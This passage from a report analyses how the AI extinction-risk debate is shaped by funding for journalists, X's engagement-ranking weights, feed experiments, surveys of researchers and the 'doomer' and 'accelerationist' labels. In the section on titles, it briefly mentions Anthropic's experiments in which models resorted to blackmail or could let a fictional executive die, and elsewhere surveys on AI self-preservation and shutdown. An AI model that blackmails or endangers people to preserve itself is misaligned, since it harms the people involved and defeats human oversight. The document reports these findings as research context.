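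Tarbell says it keeps "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output", according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The blogger Stephen Downes replies that Tarbell has already used its influence by choosing the fellows. A firewall doesn't address this, because a funder who picks people who already worry about AI doesn't need to edit their work. But that doesn't make their stories wrong. Comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would provide much better evidence than a list of donors.

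OpenAI's specific complaint looks weak, since the accounts show that the Future of Life Institute supplied $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's income. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. A newspaper can easily disclose the funding in a sentence at the end of an article, and readers who learn about it from a hostile outlet will trust the reporter less than if the newspaper had told them.

AI companies give money to newsrooms too. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash given over the last few years. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, would not vet donors for their politics but urges caution about OpenAI. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that in September 2026 the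 company promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme that helps local newsrooms use AI.

About a week later, Tarbell pledged to spend the same amount, $10 million, on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

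Tarbell's money is more directly tied to coverage, because it pays for reporting about AI, while OpenAI's fellowship money pays for newsrooms to use AI. Still, a local paper that relies on OpenAI for cash and software has a reason to cover the company less critically. Weiss-Blatt advises reporters to ask who funds anyone who warns of out-of-control AI. That is good advice, and reporters have just as much reason to ask who funds anyone who tells them not to worry.

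## How reposts and feed ranking decide which posts are seen

On social media, a claim about AI and extinction can reach millions of people without an editor approving it. Its reach depends largely on how often users repost it, or share it with their own followers (called retweeting before Twitter became X). It also depends on engagement ranking, which orders each user's feed by how that user is likely to react. Researchers have studied reposting and ranking quite thoroughly, but mostly with posts about party politics, so applying their results to AI risk takes some guesswork.

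### How small differences in reposting add up

Suppose each view of a post leads, on average, to R further views through reposts. One initial view then produces R more, those produce R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). A post with an R of 0.80 averages five views in total for each initial view. Raising R by 20%, to 0.96, increases that total to 25.

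R is the chance that a viewer reposts, multiplied by the number of people who see each repost. If each repost reaches 200 people, R is 0.80 when 0.40% of viewers repost and 0.96 when 0.48% do. The fivefold difference in reach comes from fewer than one extra repost per thousand viewers. A careful post could therefore lose most of its potential audience even if nearly everyone who saw it treated it the same way as a blunt one.

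The effect is this large only when R is close to 1. At an R of 0.10, a 20% increase lifts the total only from 1.11 views to 1.14. Most posts probably have a low R. Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein (2012) found that the vast majority of online cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. R also tends to fall as a post spreads, because later viewers have often seen it already or care less about the subject. The formula matters mainly for the few posts that travel far, which are the ones people outside the field are likely to see.

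### What people repost

William Brady and colleagues (2017) examined about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that tweets got about 20% more retweets for each word that expressed both emotion and moral judgement, such as "hate".

A tweet's retweet count already includes the retweets made further down the chain, so a 20% rise in retweets means a smaller rise in R. If R starts at 0.80, it only has to rise to about 0.83 for total retweets to go up by 20%, and total views then go from 5 to 5.8. One more moral-emotional word might give a post a modest advantage, but far less than a fivefold one.

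Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) questioned whether moral-emotional words give posts even a modest advantage. In several sets of tweets, they found that counting these words predicted retweets no better than counting the letters X, Y and Z. Almost any pattern can look significant in very large, noisy datasets. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a replication and a meta-analysis of about 4.8 million messages, in which each moral-emotional word was associated with a little over 10% more sharing. The effect is probably real on average, but it is small and varies between topics, so it may not hold for AI.

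Steve Rathje, Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) found a much stronger pattern in 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of the post being shared. If people treat the AI dispute the same way, posts that mock "doomers" (a usually hostile label for people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously) or attack AI company bosses will spread further than posts about the evidence. The effect may be weaker for AI, though, because hostility between Republicans and Democrats has had far longer to develop.

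In the study closest to this report's subject, Todd Pezzuti, James Leonhardt and Caleb Warren (2021) found that brands' posts on Facebook and Twitter got more likes, comments and shares when they used words such as "always" and "completely". They think certainty makes a brand seem more powerful. A scientist's p(doom) is a very different case, because people may want confidence from a brand and caution from a scientist. Still, "AI will kill us all" has the advantage of being short as well as certain, so the result may well carry over.

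Fear may also help a post spread. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) found that *New York Times* readers were more likely to email articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to email sad ones. In the Upworthy headline tests, sad words tended to increase clicks and fearful words tended to reduce them, which suggests that people click and share for different reasons. Berger and Milkman also found that positive articles were shared more than negative ones overall, so an enthusiastic post about AI curing cancer might spread as well as a frightening one about extinction. A post saying that the evidence is mixed might spread less than either because it wouldn't provoke awe or anxiety.

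### How X scores a post

X publishes more about its ranking than most platforms do. Its software predicts the chance that a particular user will take each of many actions on a post. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Actions that signal dislike, such as blocking the author, have negative weights.

In 2023, Twitter first released the weights its feed ranking gives to likes, retweets and replies. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's CSMaP, reported that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. These numbers soon became outdated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often adjust their weights, and that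 Twitter had already updated the file once since the release.

In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system, which makes its predictions with a model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X published the working weights on 13 August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one user's reading of the August code, lists about sixty predicted actions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234.

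The weights apply to the predicted chances that one viewer will like, reply to or report a post, not to a count of what other people have done. People soon missed this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and told each other that one report cancels 468 likes. The claim that "a reply is worth 27 retweets" is wrong for the same reason. Few people ever report a post, so the predicted chance of a report is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

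A made-up example shows how the formula can favour a blunt post. Suppose a user is somewhat more likely to like a careful post about AI risk, but four times as likely to reply to a blunt one, perhaps to argue. The weight for pressing "not interested" was −43.2 in August, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows the code releases. The table gives the chance of each action, with the resulting points in brackets.

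| Predicted action | Weight | Careful post | Blunt post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% (0.030) | 4% (0.020) |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% (0.025) | 2% (0.100) |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% (0.040) | 0.2% (0.040) |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% (−0.043) | 0.2% (−0.086) |
| Total | | 0.052 | 0.074 |

The blunt post ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, although they are less likely to like it. If the chance of pressing "not interested" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, the blunt post's score would drop to 0.030 and the careful post would rank higher. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether annoyed users argue with a post or ask to see fewer posts like it.

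X then multiplies the total score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the same discount applies to reposts and replies from accounts the user does follow, which puts them at a disadvantage to those accounts' original posts. X also reduces the score of an author's second post in a feed to 62.5% of its value, the third to 43.75%, and so on down to 25%, so that one person can't easily fill the feed.

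These details keep changing. Mick found that by early December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts written to attract replies, so that predicted replies would stop counting towards their scores, although Mick could not confirm that the last setting needed for this was switched on. Another piece of code, not yet active, would cut the score of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this measure "negativity", so its engineers apparently suspect that people often share posts they dislike.

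In October, Musk announced models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes the effect on users' feeds as uncertain. Giving reading time more weight could help long explanations of AI risk. It had little weight in the August code, where a predicted 125 seconds of viewing added as many points as a 100% chance of a like.

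### What ranking does to feeds and opinions

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for about 800 users in early 2023. Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected, and said these made them feel worse about their political opponents. Anger was already common in the chronological feed, so the ranking made an existing problem worse.

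Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and then examined each user's feeds, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). X was more likely to boost posts into the ranked feed if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them. The team's explanation for this mismatch is plausible. People often reply to a post because it offends them, and the software counts the reply as interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that Democrats see more of this material, for reasons that remain unclear. An earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), found no correlation between the order of posts ranked by users' own values and the order in their engagement feeds.

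By the same logic, someone who keeps replying to extinction warnings to call them nonsense will see more of them, particularly the ones most likely to start an argument. That person could easily conclude that everyone worried about AI is a fanatic. Epstein's team did not study posts about AI specifically, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the topic.

It is harder to show that ranking changes what people think. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In a companion study, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reposts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news and knew less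 about the news afterwards, but their opinions stayed about the same.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another null result, from an experiment that reduced the number of like-minded posts in people's feeds. It also cites a field experiment in which the news in people's feeds did affect their hostility towards the other party.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching X's feed ranking on changed users' activity and some of their political views, but switching it off did not. In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more active and more conservative on some current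 issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from whom people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative activists, some users began following them, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the ranking was switched off. If so, experiments that switch a ranking off, like Meta's, would miss much of its influence. But only about 1,200 people in the main sample had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over X's default. They may be easier to influence than other users, and the estimates for them are imprecise (the 4.7 points could be anywhere between 0.7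 and 8.7).

They also found that the ranking demoted posts by traditional news outlets. If X still does this, a user's summary of an AI story may reach more people than the story itself and any qualifiers the reporter managed to keep in it.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by using a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 people during the 2024 US election campaign. They moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Moving the posts up made people's feelings towards the other party about two points colder on a 100-point scale, and moving them down made their feelings about two points warmer. This change is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

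None of these experiments measured attitudes to AI. A feed might change people's views on superintelligence more easily than their long-held party loyalties, because many people have barely thought about superintelligence. The results on X fit this guess, since opinions on current events moved and party loyalty didn't. But it is still a guess, and the Meta experiments are a good reason not to assume that every frightening post changes its readers' minds.

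### Why loud opinions look common

A small share of users writes most of what people read on social media. *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory* (2024), a review by Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Van Bavel, reports that about 10% of users write 97% of political tweets, and that about 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce a third of all content. The people who post most also tend to have the most extreme opinions. Readers assume the posts they see represent what people think, so they overestimate how extreme and hostile others are.

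Suppose that 1,000 people have a view on whether AI will cause human extinction. Nine hundred are unsure and post about it once a month. Fifty are certain that it will, fifty are certain that the danger is imaginary, and each of these hundred people posts 30 times a month. The unsure are 90% of the people but write only 23% of the posts (900 of 3,900).

If people also repost confident posts a little more, so that R is 0.60 for those and 0.50 for the rest, the unsure posts' share of views falls from 23% to 19%. In this example, reposting adds little to the distortion, which comes mostly from who posts. X's discount for an author's second and third posts would weaken the effect but not remove it, because the discount limits each author separately and there are a hundred confident authors.

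Someone who knew the field only from a feed like this would be unlikely to realize that most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 held views somewhere in between.

### What anyone has measured about AI posts

There is little direct evidence on how posts about AI risk spread. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) collected 1.39 million tweets about AI from verified accounts and several hundred thousand newspaper articles, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identify three main debates: how people create AI, whether it has something like a mind, and how to use it, including whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also mention that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar ways of seeing AI.

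But Anthis and colleagues analysed the topics people wrote about, which doesn't show whether careful tweets reached fewer people than blunt ones. Their search terms included "bot" and "big data", so many of the tweets had nothing to do with extinction. Their data also end on 20 April 2023, about a month before the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Later that year, Twitter shut down the data service they had used, which may be one reason newer measurements are scarce.

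No published study appears to have compared the reach of AI-risk posts with and without their qualifiers. The claim that nuanced posts about AI reach fewer people on social media is therefore an extrapolation from studies of politicians, news outlets and brands. The extrapolation is reasonable because replies and reposts work the same way whatever the topic. However, the size of the effect is unknown, and a famous person's careful posts could easily reach more people than an obscure person's blunt ones.

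One of the YouTuber Drew Spartz's videos comes close to a direct test of how much a title matters. The video, about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, flopped at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it went on to get 10 million views. The word came from a detail in Anthropic's research, presumably a test in which models could leave a fictional executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic had called that set-up less realistic than the blackmail one, so the title that drew a much larger audience was based on weaker evidence. One video can't show how much of the gain was due to the title, since YouTube might have started recommending it more for other reasons. But creators who have an experience like this will probably choose more alarming titles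 in future.

### Paying for reach

Campaigners with money can pay someone who already has an audience instead of relying on reposts. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025), in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, argue that creators now have much of the influence editors once had. Creators have to appeal to their followers and also rank well in feeds, so many study which titles and formats do well. Experts often find this hard because they were trained to sound formal and detached.

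ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drawn far more views through paid collaborations and sponsorship than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on that channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. Many of SciShow's regular viewers would have watched that week's episode whatever its topic, so the figures reflect the size of its audience more than the public's interest in warnings about AI.

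Other groups train or fund creators. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects through a digital media programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, requires 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society, which can include job losses as well as catastrophe.

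Some sponsored videos have sensational titles, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You," but others cover drier subjects, such as how to measure the speed of AI progress. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for an episode and told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. On his own channel he has interviewed both a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and critics of AI companies' hype. His viewers may hear a wider range of opinion than people who see only posts that spread without paid promotion. DiResta and Kleinfeld also point out that podcasts often last one to three hours, which leaves time to state a claim's conditions and time horizon.

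Industry has far more money to spend, but it is harder to say how much of it goes to creators. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump support political action committees that accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress. In late 2025, one of these committees, Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how much, if any, went to creators. It also wouldn't include what AI companies pay creators to promote their products. Those promotions are ordinary marketing, but they still fill feeds with cheerful posts about AI.

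It would be misleading to compare the Future of Life Institute's $1.2 million a year with Leading the Future's $10 million, because the first is a budget for creators and the second pays for a whole political campaign. Viewers have the same interest in knowing who paid for a video, whichever side it was. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the money going to opposing camps has already polarised the field, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

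## How a range of views becomes two camps

People usually call the opposing camps in the AI debate doomers and accelerationists. An accelerationist believes that AI development should go faster and that most calls for restraint do harm. Both words are much older than the current debate, and it is hard to tell from either what a particular person thinks.

### Where the labels came from

In the 2000s, "doomer" was internet slang for someone who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial civilisation. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a gloomy young man with a cigarette, and it came to mean anyone who had given up hope. The term spread in arguments about AI around 2022 and 2023. Yudkowsky was an easy target for the label because he had announced on April Fools' Day 2022 that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity die "with dignity".

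"Accelerationist" had several other meanings before it was applied to AI. Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light* features Accelerationists, rebels who want to share advanced technology with ordinary people. The critic Benjamin Noys revived the word around 2010 to attack theorists who hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it. Some left-wing writers then adopted it, and white supremacists who wanted to hasten society's collapse through violence adopted it separately. The AI version, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a joke about effective altruism. People put "e/acc" in their own profiles, but few call themselves doomers, a name that came from the other camp.

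Those opponents use the name "doomer" broadly. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, lists the publicity successes of "so-called Doomers", including Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller, a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Marcus himself signed. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, starts with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and then says that many "doomers" are the people building these systems. But Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said only that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, while Yudkowsky regards extinction as nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions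 came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

How many researchers count as doomers depends on how broadly the label is defined. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, about half gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but at most 16% can have given 90% or more.

A separate quarrel had divided researchers for years before either label caught on. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2018 Seth Baum described a split between "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who want it on what AI may become. The quarrel grew bitter in March 2023, when the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors replied that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and overlooked the harm companies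 were already causing, and they asked for regulation to enforce transparency.

Critics like these don't fit on a line from doomer to accelerationist. People who fear extinction may take them for defenders of the industry because they dismiss that danger, while accelerationists see them as enemies of progress because they want regulation. Anthis and colleagues cite a scheme by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues that can include these critics. It sorts stories about AI into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks.

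### What surveys of researchers show

The best support for a two-camp picture comes from a small survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). It asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how much they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought others overstate catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and that humans can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the first worldview "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable agent".

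But these are clusters of beliefs, and people may not cluster the same way. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light group. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

Field doesn't report how many respondents belonged to each cluster, but the totals imply that some belonged to neither. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, an "agent" belief, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, a "tool" belief. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can reasonably think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it.

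Others leave out this middle group when they describe the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Field's finding as two polarised camps, one with a low p(doom) and the other with a high one, although Field reports no p(doom) for either cluster. To illustrate the range of opinion, it lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. Nobody on that list is near 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys.

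Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought humans could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also had respondents read a short article, but even a vivid warning barely changed their answers. The sample is also weak, since about one in ten of those invited took part. It included at most about ten safety researchers, who came mainly from the fellowship that funded the survey.

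A much larger survey found no single dividing line. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses. The team's report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers "do not speak with one voice". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail and cites a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, which grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) includes some further UCL figures.

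| Question | One side | Other side | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL: is artificial general intelligence inevitable? | 51% yes | 24% no | 25% |
| UCL: should AI develop as fast as possible? | 29% yes | about 40% no | about 31% |
| UCL: does AI bring more benefits or more risks? | 54% benefits | 9% risks | 33% equal |
| Bao: view of AI's effects on society | 20.6% positive | 9.5% sceptical | 69.9% |

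In Bao's survey, the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The table shows that a substantial share of the field takes neither side on the questions that supposedly divide it. None of these questions was about extinction, so the table can't show how many researchers are undecided about that.

The UCL finding that gets the most attention is that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. The question was open-ended ("What one thing most worries you about AI?"), and even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6%. A further 4% named alignment and control, which are hard to separate from existential risk. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or war, so the result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues overreach when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology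 rather than a potential superintelligence, because half of the respondents think artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Karanam overreaches further in a headline, asking whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answering "Our survey suggests not".

Some of the UCL results don't fit neatly into two camps. Researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable were more likely than those who don't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people who fear superintelligence and the people who want to build it quickly therefore share this belief in inevitability, which many of their colleagues reject. This may be why Ball finds the distinction between "boosters" and "doomers" less clear than it looks.

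Opinion has probably moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority depends on counting "slowing" and "stopping" together, which groups people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a permanent ban. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a more informative question, in which national security practitioners compared the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe with the highest chance they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. For 61%, the chance was already at or above that threshold. Someone who gives that answer may well want America to lead in AI and also think it is going too fast, and neither label describes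 that combination.

The American public doesn't divide neatly into two camps either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About half of those polled also thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

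### Why the extremes are easier to see

Many people hold views between the two camps, but they are hard to notice, partly because they are less likely to speak up. *Unpopular ideas attract poor advocates*, a LessWrong post, argues that promoting an unpopular idea to outsiders is unpleasant, so those who do it tend to be its strongest believers, people who don't mind annoying others, and people who enjoy strange ideas. According to the post, moderates decide that joining in isn't worth the trouble, and outsiders conclude that the remaining advocates represent everyone who holds the idea. The post offers no data, and commenters object that people with unpopular views often know the counterarguments better than anyone else, and that the worst advocates may prefer popular ideas.

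Research on politics supports part of the argument, since it finds that the people who post most tend to have the most extreme opinions. The evidence for AI is only suggestive. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard whose median p(doom) was about ten times the median in a survey of AI researchers. People who come to hear about extinction are therefore probably not typical, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

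A second possibility is that each side quotes the other's worst spokesmen, a habit bloggers have called "nutpicking" since 2006. Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues (2022) studied 1.5 million Twitter users and found that people shared posts from their own side's politicians and pundits 13 times as often as posts from the other side's, and often added a negative comment when they did share an opponent's. This shows that people quote opponents to criticise them, but not that they pick the worst ones. If they did, each side would be expected to overestimate how extreme the other is, and there is evidence of this in American politics. In a 2019 study by the group More in Common, Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly twice as many of their opponents held extreme views as really did. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study on AI, though it would be easy to ask people on each side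 to guess the other side's p(doom) and compare the guesses with the real answers.

The hardest claim to test is that people with mixed views get attacked from both sides, then go quiet or join one. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people who think they are in the minority keep their opinions to themselves, which she called a spiral of silence. A meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) found a real but weak relationship, with a correlation of about 0.1. The studies also looked at people who feel outnumbered, which isn't quite the same as being caught between two camps. The idea that moderates on AI are falling silent or picking a side is therefore still conjecture.

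Some people with nuanced views do speak publicly. Marcus, who fits neither camp, thinks AI is already causing serious harm but rejects the warnings of extinction. He spent part of his September article defending Coxon against what he called lies about Coxon's career. Narayanan and Kapoor's heavily qualified essay found a large audience. But all three have established platforms, and a junior researcher may reasonably be more cautious. Dietterich's refusal to take the survey suggests that opinions can also be lost in a less visible way. If other researchers also declined because the survey looked like a doomer project, the label made the results less representative.

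### Whether the warnings are advertising

The camps distrust each other partly because some people suspect that extinction warnings are marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that AI companies need investors to believe they are building the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat to the species. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Ball argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand, so that danger seems to prove their genius. Marcus thinks a decade of doomer talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with venture capitalists adding billions after each new alarm.

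Serazio, Ball and Marcus are making a claim about the effect of the companies' warnings, which is harder to dismiss than an accusation of bad faith. None of them says the companies are simply lying. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may be real. Ball thinks the companies have come to believe their own myth, and Marcus says there is good reason to think at least some company insiders mean what they say.

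This theory is also hard to prove. Investment grew enormously while the warnings were circulating, but ChatGPT and its successors also gained hundreds of millions of users in those years, and Marcus doesn't try to separate the two causes. Serazio's own research doesn't fit the theory well either. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that the companies don't use extinction to sell their products. Serazio could answer that the warnings impress investors, while the commercials are meant for customers.

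Many of the people warning about AI have no AI to sell, and some want to halt its development, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would shut down the research AI companies depend on. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing AI development until safeguards exist and banning superintelligence. More than two-thirds of US voters supported the idea in a poll reported by Common Dreams.

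Some warnings also target a company by name. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* attacked Anthropic for trying to build AI that can build its own successors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, so people evidently don't always say what suits their financial interests. But critics without an AI product can have other interests. MIRI relies on donations, and its leaders have a book to sell.

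The charge is stronger against the companies themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. A rule that slows everyone hurts the leading company much less than slowing down alone, and it might keep smaller competitors out. Ng accused large technology companies in 2023 of stoking fear of extinction for that reason. Companies also risk little by calling for restraint if nobody expects it to happen, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

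There is some evidence that company leaders held these beliefs before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so he wasn't advertising it, though he may have been building support for a new organisation. Coxon wrote in September 2026 that executives and senior researchers often soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If they were using fear as advertising, they would presumably express more of it in public than in private. Coxon's is one former employee's account, and outsiders can't check it.

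Even knowing everything about a speaker's motives would not settle whether the danger is real. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. An outsider with nothing to gain has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. The outsider's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25% (0.06 ÷ 0.24). A company that profits from alarm might have a 90% chance of giving the warning if the danger is serious and a 60% chance if it isn't, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 14% (0.09 ÷ 0.63). If the company would be equally likely to give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

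The estimate doesn't fall in any of these cases. Proof that a warning is pure marketing makes it worthless as evidence, but doesn't show that AI is safe. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's number as unscientific, would lose chip sales in an AI slowdown, but that doesn't make him wrong about the number.

### Attempts to restate the middle

Several people have tried to describe a position between the camps. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that researchers on present and future harms had overlapping interests, since work on making today's systems more reliable and transparent could help with later ones. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines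 and secure software, and to be more careful with ones that could overpower them. Using the accelerationists' suffix made the idea easy to remember, but it also gave people another camp to join.

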